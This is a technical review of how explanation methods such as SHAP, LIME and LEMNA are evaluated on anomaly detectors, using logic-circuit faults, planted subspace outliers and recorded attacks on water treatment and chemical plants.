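The correct explanation scores zero because the fault happened to move *x₃* to its dataset average, so replacing it with that average changes nothing. Attributing the anomaly to the two healthy sensors earns the full score. For this record, *x₃* should be replaced with 1.8, the value implied by the other two readings, not with the dataset average.

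Categorical features cause similar trouble. Network data often record the protocol as several 0/1 fields, one for each possible protocol. The mean of such a field is a fraction, such as 0.7, but in any real connection the field is either 0 or 1.

This problem is worse for anomaly detectors than for classifiers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that replacement creates odd inputs that the model never trained on, so its output there is extrapolation. That makes a classifier's output unreliable. A detector is built to give odd inputs high scores, so the oddness that replacement introduces directly affects the score the experimenter is measuring.

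There are two possible reasons LIME did worse than random choice on both datasets. Its attributions may have had nothing to do with the autoencoder's error, or it may have found features that mattered a great deal but whose replacement mean values clashed badly with the rest of the record. A feature closely tied to many others can be both important to the detector and harmful to replace. The test can't separate these possibilities, and the same uncertainty applies to SHAP's small win. The random control does show that a falling error is evidence for an explanation only if it falls clearly further than it does with random features.

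In Diop's median-replacement test, LIME clearly beat random choice, and SHAP did better still. The test subtracts the result of removing features from the result of restoring them, so some of the distortion from strange inputs appears in both results and cancels out. Diop's detector also scores a record by how far it lies from the median in many directions, so moving a feature to its median usually lowers the score. With an autoencoder, which learns how features depend on each other, the same change may not lower the score.

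In Diop's comparison, SHAP queried the detector 9,745 times for each explanation and LIME only 600 times, so the extra queries may account for part of SHAP's lead.

Researchers have proposed several repairs, mostly for image classifiers, and *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) lists some of them. ROAR retrains the model after removing the features, so that the model has been trained on data with those gaps. ROAD skips the retraining and fills the gaps with estimated values. The ROAD paper also found that the shape of the removed region can reveal an image's class. The video study compares each deletion with a random deletion of the same size, the same control that made the credit card result much less impressive.

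Both repairs have problems with unsupervised detectors. Retraining one without some of its features produces a different detector, and an explanation of the old one need not fit it. Filling the gaps with estimates works better in the pipe example. Estimating *x₃* from the other two readings gives 1.8, and estimating *x₁* the same way gives 0.1. Either estimate brings the score to 0, as does estimating *x₂*. This removes the artefact but leaves the three sensors tied, as they should be when only the record and the rule are available. Estimates also require a model of normal data, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that someone must verify that model too.

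Choosing a different fixed value replaces one problem with another. *Back to the Baseline* (2025), a study of image classifiers, found that the replacements that remove the most information also push images away from the training data fastest. It also found a flaw in tests that start from an emptied image and restore the highest-ranked parts. The emptied image is already far from the training data, so the methods that make it resemble that data again in the fewest steps score best.

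### Faults in digital circuits

Antwarg Friedman and colleagues wanted to create anomalies in a way that accounts for the relations between features. They objected that Takeishi and Kawahara had altered features without regard to the others and then treated the altered features as the correct explanation. They instead started from four standard digital circuits, which are networks of logic gates. Each gate takes inputs of 0 or 1 and outputs 0 or 1. An AND gate outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1, and a NAND gate outputs 0 only if all its inputs are 1.

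To create anomalies, they replaced one gate in a circuit with its negation, such as a NAND gate with an AND gate. They made four faulty versions of each circuit, each with the fault in a different place. For the original and each faulty version, they wrote out the truth table, which lists the outputs for every possible combination of inputs. A row of a faulty table is anomalous if any output differs from the original circuit's output for the same inputs.

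| Circuit | Function | Inputs | Outputs | Rows | Anomalous rows, by version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C17 | six NAND gates | 5 | 2 | 32 | 63% to 100% |
| 74182 | carry logic for adding numbers | 9 | 5 | 512 | 67% to 100% |
| 74283 | addition | 9 | 5 | 512 | 53% to 100% |
| 74181 | arithmetic and logic | 14 | 8 | 16,384 | 88% to 100% |

In seven of the 16 faulty versions, every row is anomalous, whereas anomalies are rare in fraud or machine failure. This difference doesn't matter for the explanations, because the experiment involves no learning from data. The detector is a stand-in for an autoencoder that maps the rows of one table to those of the other, and it never makes a mistake. As in the autoencoder study, SHAP or LIME explains each wrong output separately.

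The ground truth comes from an algorithm that traces a wrong output back to the inputs:

1. Compute the value at every gate of the faulty circuit for the row in question.
2. At the gate that produces the wrong output, flip each incoming value on its own and see whether the gate's output changes. If no single flip changes it, try flipping pairs, and so on.
3. Follow the values that made a difference back to the gates that produced them and repeat the second step there. Stop at the circuit's inputs.

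The inputs reached this way are the ground truth. In the smallest circuit, C17, the second output is *o₂* = *z₄* NAND *z₃*, where *z₃* = *z₂* NAND *i₂*, *z₄* = *i₅* NAND *z₂* and *z₂* = *i₃* NAND *i₄*. If *z₄* becomes an AND gate, then in the row where *i₂* to *i₅* are all 0, *z₂* and *z₃* are 1, *z₄* is 0 and *o₂* is 1, although the healthy circuit would output 0. Flipping *z₄* changes *o₂*, but flipping *z₃* does not. Flipping *i₅* changes *z₄*, but flipping *z₂* does not. The ground truth for this row is therefore *i₅* alone.

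### Scores of SHAP and LIME on the circuits

Antwarg Friedman and colleagues tested Kernel SHAP, LIME and Sampling SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling instead of fitting a linear model. They ranked features by the absolute size of their attributions and scored the rankings with three measures. Mean reciprocal rank is based here on the highest-ranked correct feature. R-precision is the share of correct features among the top *R*, where *R* is the number of features in the ground truth. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at the positions of the correct features. If two features are correct and an explanation ranks them first and third, R-precision is 1/2 and average precision is (1 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.83.

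Each cell gives the mean reciprocal rank, the mean average precision and the mean R-precision, in that order:

| Circuit | Kernel SHAP | Sampling SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| C17 | 0.92, 0.86, 0.80 | 0.90, 0.84, 0.79 | 0.66, 0.60, 0.51 |
| 74182 | 0.92, 0.76, 0.65 | 0.92, 0.71, 0.69 | 0.65, 0.57, 0.45 |
| 74283 | 0.89, 0.63, 0.68 | 0.89, 0.60, 0.65 | 0.74, 0.53, 0.50 |
| 74181 | 0.86, 0.48, 0.63 | 0.82, 0.37, 0.69 | 0.20, 0.14, 0.12 |

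Both SHAP methods had a significantly higher mean reciprocal rank than LIME and did not differ significantly from each other. SHAP usually ranked a correct input at or near the top even in the largest circuit, but its average precision fell by almost half from the smallest circuit to the largest. SHAP's top feature would therefore often be useful to an engineer, but its ranking would be a poor guide to the complete list of correct inputs.

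The study doesn't compare the methods with a random ordering of the inputs, which makes LIME's scores look better than they are. In the version of C17 with the altered *z₄*, the ground truth contains 2.3 of the five inputs on average, so a random ordering would have a mean reciprocal rank of 0.67 and an R-precision of 0.46. LIME's averages over all four versions were 0.66 and 0.51. For the largest circuit, which has 14 inputs, a random ordering would have a mean reciprocal rank of at least 0.23, and LIME's was 0.20. SHAP scored far above chance on both circuits.

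Antwarg Friedman and colleagues suspect that LIME failed on the largest circuit because it has many features with complex relations between them. An XOR gate, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, shows how these two factors can combine. If the inputs are 1 and 0 and all input combinations are equally common, SHAP attributes 0.25 to each of the gate's inputs, however many irrelevant inputs the circuit has.

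With its default kernel width and with 0 and 1 treated as categories, LIME gives each of the two relevant inputs a weight of 0.22 when there are no others. Adding 12 irrelevant inputs lowers these weights to 0.03, because the kernel widens with the number of features. Distant perturbed copies then count almost as much as close ones, and across all copies neither relevant input alone predicts the output. With 5,000 copies, the sampling error is about 0.014, which is enough for an irrelevant input to outrank a relevant one.

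SHAP's scores are probably somewhat inflated too. Antwarg Friedman and colleagues tried reference sets of different sizes for each circuit, from 10% to 80% of the rows for the largest one, and kept the size that gave the best results. Someone explaining a real alert can't choose the size this way, because they don't have the right answers. They also advise that larger reference sets are generally more reliable, but the best size for the largest circuit was only 20% of the rows.

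They also added two, four or six irrelevant inputs to the circuits and scored each method by (100 − *A*)/*A₀*, where *A₀* and *A* are the R-precision in percent without and with the irrelevant inputs. Lower scores are better. For C17, Kernel SHAP scored about 0.24 regardless of the number of irrelevant inputs, while LIME scored between 0.96 and 1.04. For 74182 with four irrelevant inputs, Kernel SHAP scored 0.41 and LIME 2.20.

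If LIME's R-precision without noise was the 45% in the table above, a score of 2.20 means it fell to about 1%. Random guessing would do better, since even a single correct feature among 13 inputs would rank first about 8% of the time. A result so far below chance suggests a problem with the setup in addition to LIME's sensitivity to noise.

One possible explanation is the way LIME created its altered copies. Antwarg Friedman and colleagues write that LIME draws values from a normal distribution and rescales them to the mean and spread of the reference set. This produces inputs such as 0.37, for which a logic gate has no defined output. LIME can also treat 0 and 1 as categories and draw only those two values, which would have been a fairer test.

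### Where the exact Shapley value gets no marks

The tracing algorithm examines one gate at a time, and this can make its answer differ from what happens when an input actually changes. In the faulty version of C17 with the altered *z₄*, the formula for the output simplifies to

*o₂* = *i₂* OR (*i₃* AND *i₄*) OR (NOT *i₅*).

In the row where all inputs are 1, the output is 1 for two separate reasons: *i₂* is 1, and *i₃* and *i₄* are both 1. The algorithm traces back from *o₂* through *z₄* and *z₂* to *i₃* and *i₄*, and treats these two as the ground truth. It omits *i₂*, although *i₂* is an equally good reason and keeps the output at 1 even if *i₃*, *i₄* or both are flipped.

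With all 32 rows as reference data, the exact Shapley values for this output are 0.14 for *i₂*, −0.07 for *i₅* and 0.06 each for *i₃* and *i₄*. Neither of the top two features is in the ground truth, so even exact Shapley values would get an R-precision of 0 for this row. SHAP's scores therefore fall short of 1 partly because Shapley values and the ground truth are based on different definitions of an explanation. Lee and colleagues were more cautious, providing ground truth in their benchmark for plain AND and OR rules but not for arbitrary logical formulas.

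The listed inputs may explain the output without explaining the anomaly. In the earlier row with *i₂* to *i₅* at 0, the ground truth was *i₅*. Setting *i₅* to 1 changes the faulty circuit's output from 1 to 0, but it also changes the healthy circuit's output from 0 to 1, so the outputs still differ and the row is still anomalous. Setting *i₂* to 1 instead makes both circuits output 1, which removes the anomaly. The ground truth leaves out *i₂*, the input that separates this row from a normal one.

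The benchmark inherits this from the autoencoder method, which explains a feature's rebuilt value rather than its error. An engineer would repair neither input, because the fault is in gate *z₄*, which is not a feature in the table. Antwarg Friedman and colleagues say they look for the inputs that contribute to an anomaly and do not try to diagnose the broken component.

### What binary data with exact rules leave out

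A truth table contains every combination of inputs exactly once, so the inputs are independent, as Kernel SHAP assumes. Mixing the inputs of two rows always produces a valid row, whereas mixing flow readings can produce a state that no plant could be in. The circuits therefore avoid the flaw that spoiled the replacement test, but they also test SHAP under its most favourable conditions.

Real detectors also have to allow for tolerances. The readings of two flow sensors never add up exactly to that of the third, so a detector has to decide how large a gap is worth reporting, whereas a bit in a circuit is either right or wrong. The circuits therefore can't show whether an explanation method fails to distinguish a reading slightly above normal from one a hundred times too high, an error that LIME's default quartiles cause. The irrelevant inputs in the noise test are also unrelated to the real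 ones. Antwarg Friedman and colleagues suggest going further by flipping random bits, as errors in data collection might, or by adding noise that follows the relations between features.

With continuous features, asking what happens when an input changes becomes ambiguous. A bit has only one other value, so changing it slightly is the same as replacing it entirely. A flow of 0.9 could drop to 0.89 or to 0, and the best method depends on which change the experimenter is asking about.

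In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) trained a small neural network to classify records with three features, using labels from a known formula. They computed the ground truth from the trained network by lowering each feature by one hundredth of its range and recording the change in the output. They then scored each method's attributions against this ground truth, with a score of 1 meaning that every feature gets exactly the right share.

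The gradient, which is the slope of the network's output with respect to each feature, scored 0.98, while Kernel SHAP scored 0.60 and LIME 0.56. The test favored the gradient because it defined the true explanation by the effect of lowering a feature by a hundredth, which is almost the definition of the slope. Kernel SHAP instead measured the effect of replacing features with 0, which is also reasonable. If the experimenters had defined the truth that way, the ranking might well have reversed.

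## Outliers planted in small groups of features

An outdoor temperature of −5 °C is ordinary in January and a heating system that uses almost no energy is ordinary in July, but the two together suggest a broken boiler. A record with both values is a subspace outlier, because each value is ordinary by itself and only the combination is unusual. A subspace is a subset of the features.

Suppose temperature and heating energy each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of −0.95 because heating rises as the temperature falls. A record with −1.5 for both is unremarkable in each feature, since 13% of normal values lie at least that far from the mean. But the two values normally almost cancel out, so their sum has a standard deviation of only 0.32. In this record the sum is −3, more than nine standard deviations from its mean.

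Such an outlier is easy to miss among other features. If the building has 98 other sensors unrelated to the pair, the squared distance of a normal record from the mean is about 100, give or take 14. The faulty pair contributes 4.5 to the squared distance instead of the usual 2. A detector that compares whole records by distance would probably miss the broken boiler, and an explanation would have to pick the right pair out of 4,950.

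Many experiments plant outliers that are much easier to explain. *Extending Decision Predicate Graphs for Comprehensive Explanation of Isolation Forest* (2025) uses 200 records with six features. It creates each outlier by multiplying two or four values by four or five times the feature's standard deviation. Values that large usually stand out on their own, so an explanation method can succeed by checking one feature at a time.

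### Three detectors and four ways to search

*A Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Explanation Algorithms* (Myrtakis, Christophides and Simon, 2021) tested explanations on true subspace outliers. Its synthetic data came from the inventors of HiCS, one of the methods it compared. The inventors divided the features into groups of two to five, placed dense clusters of records in each group, and moved five records per group away from all the clusters. If any feature of the group is left out, the moved records blend in with the rest.

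Myrtakis and colleagues took the largest of these datasets, with 100 features and 1,000 records, and derived five datasets from it with 14, 23, 39, 70 and 100 features. The smallest contains four hidden groups and the largest 31.

The experiments used three detectors: the local outlier factor (LOF), the isolation forest and Fast ABOD. Fast ABOD measures the angles between the lines from a record to its nearest neighbours. For a record at the edge of the data, the neighbours all lie in similar directions, so the angles vary little.

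They paired each detector with four explainers:

- Beam scores the record on every pair of features and keeps the 100 best pairs. It then extends these by one feature at a time, keeping the 100 best groups at each step.
- RefOut scores the record on 100 random sets, each containing 70% of the features. It looks for features whose presence raises the score and combines the best of them into larger groups.
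- LookOut scores all the outliers on every group of a given size. It then picks up to 100 groups so that each outlier scores as high as possible in at least one of them.
- HiCS ignores the outliers at first and searches for groups of features that depend strongly on each other. A detector then ranks these groups.

Beam and RefOut explain one record at a time, while LookOut and HiCS summarise many outliers at once. All four return groups of features instead of a weight for each feature. They aim for correctness more than faithfulness, since they rerun the detector on subsets of the features and report the subsets where a record is unusual. Those may not be the features that produced the detector's score on the full record.

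Myrtakis and colleagues used mean average precision to score each explainer's ranking of feature groups, counting only exact matches. If a record has one correct group and the explainer ranks it fourth, the score for that record is 1/4. A group with two of the three right features gets no credit. The researchers also told each explainer how many features to look for, which an analyst with a real alert would not know.

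### Results by number of features

The table shows the pairings that Myrtakis and colleagues judged the best compromise between accuracy and running time. Each cell gives the best explainer for single records, then the best for summaries.

| Features in the hidden group | 14 features in total | 23 features in total | 39 features in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | RefOut with LOF; LookOut with LOF | RefOut with LOF; LookOut with LOF | RefOut with LOF; LookOut with LOF |
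| 3 | RefOut with LOF; LookOut with LOF | RefOut with LOF; LookOut with LOF | Beam with Fast ABOD; LookOut with LOF |
| 4 | RefOut with LOF; LookOut with LOF | Beam with isolation forest; HiCS with LOF | Beam with isolation forest; HiCS with LOF |
| 5 | RefOut with LOF; LookOut with LOF | none; HiCS with LOF | none; HiCS with LOF |

With 14 features, RefOut with LOF got perfect results for every group size. Its results got worse as features were added, because a random set containing 70% of 100 features is so large that adding or removing one feature hardly changes the outlier score.

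Beam always found the hidden pairs, since it checks every pair. It did worse on larger groups because it builds them from pairs, and outliers hidden in a group of four features look normal in any two of them. With 23 features, Beam did better with Fast ABOD and the isolation forest than with LOF, although LOF suits clustered data like these. In Beam's early steps, the scores of outliers and normal records overlapped less with the first two detectors.

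Neither Beam nor RefOut could find groups of five features once the data had 23 features, or groups of four once it had 70. A large part of the problem is the number of candidate groups, which rises from 2,002 groups of five with 14 features to 75 million with 100. With that many groups, almost any record will look isolated in some of them by chance.

HiCS handled large numbers of features better than the other methods, but its inventors had built the data around the property it searches for. Its worst result came with 39 features, where some of the hidden four-feature groups were not strongly correlated.

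Running time limits these searches too. Scoring one group took about 0.05 seconds with LOF, 0.2 with the isolation forest and 2 with Fast ABOD. To explain 100 outliers by groups of five among 70 features, Beam has to score about 2.2 million groups, which would take 30 hours with LOF and 51 days with Fast ABOD. The search also has to start again for every new batch of data. Some of the same researchers later developed PROTEUS to try to avoid this.

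### Ground truth from an exhaustive search

Myrtakis and colleagues also used three real datasets with 23 to 31 features, two on breast cancer and one of electricity meter readings. Nobody had recorded which features made any of these records unusual, so the researchers used LOF to decide. They treated the 10% of records that LOF had flagged as the outliers. For each outlier, they ran LOF on every group of two, three and four features and took the highest-scoring group of each size as the correct explanation.

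Beam with LOF then got a perfect score for every group size. For pairs this was practically guaranteed, because Beam's first step is the same search over all pairs with the same detector. For larger groups Beam can miss the best one, but it searches using the same LOF score that defined the right answer. LookOut also did well with LOF. Both did much worse with Fast ABOD and the isolation forest.

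Those lower scores may only show that the detectors disagree. Suppose LOF gives one pair of features a score of 3.1 and another pair 3.0, and the isolation forest ranks them in the opposite order. Both pairs isolate the record, but Beam gets the full score with LOF and half of it with the isolation forest. Near-ties like this are likely. In the smaller breast cancer dataset, which has 198 records, the "correct" group of four features is the highest-scoring of 31,465 groups.

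LOF played a smaller part in the planted data. The files listed the hidden groups of features and the outliers, but not which outliers belonged to which group, so Myrtakis and colleagues assigned to each group the five outliers with the highest LOF scores in those features. This use of LOF is less of a problem because the creators of the data had moved five records in each group.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Outlier Detection*, reduced the dependence on a single detector by using three. They ran the isolation forest, COPOD and HBOS on every possible subset of the features in 12 real datasets with labelled outliers. For each detector, the subset that gave an outlier its highest score became the ground truth, so each outlier had three ground truths. Because 15 features already produce 32,768 subsets, they first condensed the features of larger datasets into ten combinations of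 the originals. Explanations for those datasets therefore don't point to individual measurements.

The choice of detector made a large difference to the scores. On the Vertebral dataset, which has six features, the same SHAP explanations had a precision of 0.39 against the isolation forest's answers, 0.53 against COPOD's and 0.08 against those of HBOS. COPOD and HBOS also score each feature separately, so neither would flag the heating record, and a method gets no credit under their answers for finding an unusual combination of features. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that such annotations may not match the real explanations, and that finding those would require knowledge of each field.

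### LIME and SHAP on combinations of features

Myrtakis and colleagues left out LIME and SHAP because they considered them methods for supervised models, which need labels that are hard to get for anomalies. But both methods can also explain an anomaly score. A better reason to leave them out is that they give weights to individual features, while the benchmark expects whole groups.

Other researchers had accepted the same limitation. *Contextual Outlier Interpretation* (Liu, Shin and Hu, 2017), which introduced an explainer called COIN, trained a classifier to separate outliers from normal records and used LIME to explain it. Xu and colleagues did the same for both LIME and SHAP. The resulting LIME and SHAP scores are therefore for explanations of a model that had seen the labels, and may not carry over to an unsupervised detector.

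Xu and colleagues compared them with their own method, ATON. For each outlier, ATON collects 30 random normal records and 30 of the outlier's nearest normal neighbours. A small neural network converts the features into 64 new ones and learns a weight for each, to move the outlier far from the normal records and keep those records close together. ATON then traces the weights back to the original features.

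In the table, a score of 0.5 is chance level and 1 means every correct feature ranks above every other feature. The first row is from Xu and colleagues, and the other two are from Diop's correctness tests with the detector WAND.

| Test | SHAP | LIME | Best method designed for outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 real datasets, answers from exhaustive search | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.84 (ATON) |
| Planted outliers, features shifted separately | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 (WAND's own explanation) |
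| Planted outliers, relation between features broken | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.68 (WAND's own explanation) |

The last row comes closest to the heating example. Diop shifted three or six of the 50 to 200 features in the combined direction in which they normally vary least, so each value stayed close to normal. WAND still detected these outliers well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.91, but no method explained them well, and LIME did no better than guessing. The test may be slightly too strict, because the direction can involve some of the chosen features much more than others, and a few may hardly have moved.

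ATON's lead depends on the ground truth. Xu and colleagues also used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, to compare the sets of features that the methods reported. ATON scored 0.62, a search method called SiNNE 0.54 and COIN 0.49. *Outlier Explanation via Sum-Product Networks* (2022) tested the same three on planted outliers from the HiCS collection. With ten features, the order reversed, and COIN scored 0.93, SiNNE 0.86 and ATON 0.81. Each study also introduced its own competing method.

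Bergþórsdóttir (2020), in *Local Explanation Methods for Isolation Forest*, used the HiCS collection to test TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models made of decision trees. Of the 21 datasets, she could use only the five on which the isolation forest reached a ROC-AUC of at least 0.75, all with 10 or 20 features. She calculated that, because the trees split on random features, a path of ten splits has a 25% chance of including three particular features when there are 10 in total, and a 0.06% chance when there are 100. The forest can therefore hardly detect an outlier hidden in three features out of 100, so there is no alert to explain.

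On the five remaining datasets, Bergþórsdóttir subtracted the highest score of any irrelevant feature from the lowest score of any correct one, so a positive result means that every correct feature scored higher than every irrelevant one. TreeSHAP's averages ranged from −0.45 to 0. Her own simpler method, which uses the structure of the trees, had positive averages on the three datasets with 10 features and negative averages on the two with 20. The same was true of another simpler method, which replaces a single feature with zero and measures the change in the detector's score.

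However, she had chosen the best versions of both simpler methods on these same datasets, which gave them an advantage over TreeSHAP. She also points out that the forest may isolate a record through features other than the planted ones, in which case a faithful explanation is scored as wrong.

### How planted outliers differ from real anomalies

Planted outliers are a good way to test whether a method can detect a combination of features when no single feature reveals it. The experimenter can vary the number of features and the size of the hidden group separately to see where the method fails. Beam and RefOut, for example, failed with groups of five among 23 features. Such tests are rarely possible with real data, because the size of the correct group is unknown.

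But success on planted outliers did not carry over to the real datasets that Myrtakis and colleagues used. RefOut with LOF was perfect on the planted data with 14 features but scored very low on all three real datasets, and HiCS also did poorly on them. Most of the real outliers were visible with all features, as well as in many smaller groups of features, so there was no single hidden group to find.

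This doesn't mean that subspace outliers are rare in practice. LOF picked the real outliers by scoring complete records, and the heating example shows that such scores can miss an unusual pair. The selection may therefore have excluded the kind of outlier that the planted data contain.

The planted outliers are also simpler than a real fault would be. In the HiCS data, the hidden groups share no features, and changing a record's values in one group leaves its values in the others unchanged. A broken boiler, however, would lower room temperatures and probably change pump and valve readings over the following hours. An explanation of the resulting alert would have to separate the boiler from everything it affected.

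## Attacks on water plants and a simulated chemical plant

An attack on an industrial plant has knock-on effects, much as the broken boiler did. If an attacker reports a false level for a water tank, the controller may stop a pump, which changes the flows and pressures behind it. An operator who receives the alarm needs to know that the tank sensor is the cause. Fung and colleagues (2024) tested how well attribution methods find the feature that caused the alarm in documented attacks. At the moment of the alarm, ranking the features by raw error worked better than any of the more elaborate methods they tested, including SHAP.

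### Known manipulations in three plants

SWaT is a small working water treatment plant with 51 sensors and actuators that log a value every second, and WADI is a related water distribution system. The operators of each system first recorded normal operation and then attacked it, 32 times at SWaT and 15 times at WADI. In each attack they replaced the values of one or more components for a fixed time, and they recorded which components they changed and when the attack started and ended. Some attacks changed several components, so the 47 attacks contain 67 manipulations.

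Fung and colleagues added variety with a simulator of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant. In each 40-hour run they moved one sensor or actuator 2, 3 or 5 standard deviations above its normal mean, or 2 below it. Eleven of the 100 runs triggered a shutdown that ended the simulation, leaving 89. Unlike the planted outliers in the HiCS data, these 89 attacks include the simulated response of the rest of the plant.

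| Dataset | Manipulations | Of sensors | Of actuators | Size in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 43 | 24 | 19 | 0.06 to 36 |
| WADI | 24 | 16 | 8 | 0.5 to 91 |
| Simulated chemical plant | 89 | 56 | 33 | 2 to 5 |

A reading changed by 0.06 standard deviations still looks normal on its own, so the change could be detected only from the reading's relation to other readings. More than half of the manipulations come from the simulated plant, so an average over all three datasets depends more on the simulator than on the real attacks.

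### From a forecast to a ranking of components

Fung and colleagues trained five detectors. An autoregressive model (AR) predicts each feature from its own last ten values, and PASAD measures how far each feature's recent signal has moved from its normal pattern. Both treat every feature separately. The other three are the forecasting networks described earlier, which use the previous 50 readings of all features. The CNN slides small filters along the time axis, while the GRU and the LSTM keep a memory from one time step to the next.

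They adapted eight attribution methods to the networks:

| Method | How it attributes an alarm |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Swaps one feature's readings with its normal average and measures the change in the total error |
| LIME | Fits one linear model to altered copies of the input |
| SHAP | Estimates Shapley values from altered copies |
| LEMNA | Fits a mixture of linear models to altered copies, with a penalty that keeps the weights of neighbouring inputs similar |
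| Saliency map | Multiplies each input by the slope of the total error with respect to it |
| SmoothGrad | Averages the slopes over 50 copies with random noise |
| Integrated gradients | Averages the slopes at 200 points between an average normal input and the actual one |
| Expected gradients | Does the same from starting points drawn at random from the normal data |

LIME, SHAP and LEMNA explain a single number, but the networks output one prediction per feature. Fung and colleagues therefore picked the feature with the largest prediction error and explained the network's output for that feature, much as Antwarg and colleagues had done with autoencoders. However, the feature with the largest error may not be the one that was attacked. Suppose a false tank level has stopped a pump and the flow behind the pump now has the largest error. SHAP then explains the predicted flow, and it can rank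 the tank level first only if the network uses the level to predict the flow. The saliency map avoids this problem because it explains the total error.

Fung and colleagues introduced AvgRank to compare results across plants with different numbers of features. It divides the manipulated feature's position in the ranking by the number of features, then averages the result over all attacks. For example, if a plant has 50 features and the manipulated one ranks 1st, 5th and 24th in three attacks, these positions become 0.02, 0.10 and 0.48, so AvgRank is 0.20. An operator who checked the features in order would go through an average of 20% of them to find the manipulated one. Lower scores are better, and a random order scores about 0.5.

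The attack with the worst ranking accounts for four fifths of the AvgRank of 0.20. Mean reciprocal rank, which is 0.41 for the same three attacks, depends mostly on the attack where the right feature ranked first. A method that seldom ranks the right feature very low can therefore have a good AvgRank, even if it rarely ranks that feature first.

### Raw errors at the moment of the alarm

For every manipulation that a detector caught, Fung and colleagues took the first moment its score passed the threshold and ranked the features by their errors at that moment:

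| Detector | Manipulations caught, of 156 | Altered feature first | In the top 5 | In the top 10 | AvgRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 128 | 8% | 23% | 35% | 0.383 |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 33% | 47% | 0.304 |
| CNN | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% | 0.171 |

Even with the best detector, the altered feature had the largest error in only 39% of cases. AR and PASAD probably did worse because they ignore the relations between features. When a valve moves and the flow responds as it should, they treat the flow as a second anomaly.

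The CNN put the altered feature first more often than the GRU but had a worse AvgRank, so when the feature wasn't first, it tended to be further down the CNN's list. The comparison is also uneven because each detector is scored only on the manipulations it caught. The GRU caught the fewest, and those may have been easier to explain.

Earlier papers had reported much better results. Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, used the largest raw errors of a CNN on SWaT to locate eight out of ten attacks correctly. But they accepted between one and four features as the answer, depending on the attack, and did not test the other 22 attacks. Another earlier paper tested only two attacks. Fung and colleagues' CNN had the altered feature in its top five in 57% of cases, well below Kravchik and Shabtai's 80%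 even with a list at least as long. Fung and colleagues considered a list of five realistic because operators in a small survey had preferred several candidates to one or two.

At the moment of the alarm, SHAP, LEMNA and the saliency map all did worse than raw errors with all three networks. For the CNN, the AvgRank was 0.187 for raw errors, 0.224 for SHAP, 0.246 for LEMNA and 0.257 for the saliency map.

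### Alarms that come too early or too late to explain

Part of the reason is that the methods use different data. A raw error compares the current reading with the prediction, so it can reveal a manipulation from the first second. SHAP and the other attribution methods only divide credit among the network's inputs, which are the 50 readings before the current one. If the alarm sounds ten steps into an attack, 40 of those readings are normal, so the method has little data from the attack.

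An alarm can also come after an attack's effects have spread to other features. In one attack on SWaT, the testbed's operators set a chemical sensor called AIT504 to a false value of 16, which made the reverse osmosis stage shut down. The GRU's error on that sensor alone was too small to raise the alarm. The alarm came more than 100 seconds later, when the plant's response had pushed up the total error, and by then many other features looked abnormal.

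Fung and colleagues grouped the detected manipulations by how long after the start the alarm came. The table gives the AvgRanks for the CNN:

| Time steps from start to alarm | Manipulations | Raw error | Saliency map | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 49 | 52 | 0.253 | 0.304 | 0.279 | 0.388 |
| 50 to 99 | 10 | 0.228 | 0.145 | 0.113 | 0.122 |
| 100 or more | 41 | 0.095 | 0.225 | 0.182 | 0.096 |

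For early alarms, LEMNA's ranking was close to a random order. SHAP did best when the alarm came 50 to 99 steps after the attack started, when the window contained only attack readings and side effects had had little time to spread. But that row contains only ten manipulations, and the GRU and LSTM had 12 and 9. Raw errors did best for the latest alarms, which is hard to explain by spreading side effects alone.

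Next, they moved the window so that it began exactly when the attack did. Each method then had the first 50 readings of the attack, whenever the alarm had sounded. In the following table, "alarm" means the window ending at the alarm and "start" means the window beginning with the attack:

| Method | CNN, alarm | CNN, start | GRU, alarm | GRU, start | LSTM, alarm | LSTM, start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
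| Raw error | 0.187 | 0.164 | 0.141 | 0.146 | 0.171 | 0.177 |
| Saliency map | 0.257 | 0.164 | 0.221 | 0.150 | 0.248 | 0.192 |
| SHAP | 0.224 | 0.167 | 0.193 | 0.139 | 0.214 | 0.171 |
| LEMNA | 0.246 | 0.112 | 0.242 | 0.083 | 0.236 | 0.107 |

Fung and colleagues conclude that attribution methods outperform raw errors when the window begins with the attack. Their results clearly support this for LEMNA, which had the best score with every network. SHAP scored slightly below raw errors with the CNN and slightly above them with the other two networks, and the saliency map at best tied with raw errors. SHAP's differences from raw errors are all 0.007 or less, and its random sampling could plausibly cause differences of that size.

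When an alarm sounds, the operator also doesn't know when the attack started. Fung and colleagues therefore suggest running attributions afterwards on the plant's stored data, so that the operator can try several windows. If the alarm came early, it is simpler to wait. When they left out the alarms from the first 50 steps and kept the window at the alarm, AvgRank with the CNN fell from 0.246 to 0.101 for LEMNA and from 0.187 to 0.121 for raw errors. With the GRU, raw errors still did better, at 0.092 against LEMNA's 0.116.

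They also used the window beginning with the attack to explain manipulations that had raised no alarm. For the 53 that the CNN missed, the AvgRank of raw errors doubled to 0.334, because errors too small to raise an alarm are also too small to locate the problem. LEMNA scored 0.106, about the same as for detected manipulations. That would help an investigator who already suspects an attack. But a method that works equally well with or without an alarm may be picking out unusual input values regardless of how the detector used them. If so, LEMNA's attributions locate the manipulation correctly but are not faithful to the detector.

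The saliency map scored 0.180 for the missed manipulations. It multiplies the slope by the reading, so an extreme reading gets a large attribution even when the slope is ordinary.

### Manipulation size and component type

Larger manipulations were easier to attribute. The correlation between AvgRank and the logarithm of the manipulation's size was between about −0.3 and −0.6 for every combination of network and method. Attributions are therefore most accurate for the manipulations that operators need the least help finding, since a reading 30 standard deviations from normal is easy to spot on a chart.

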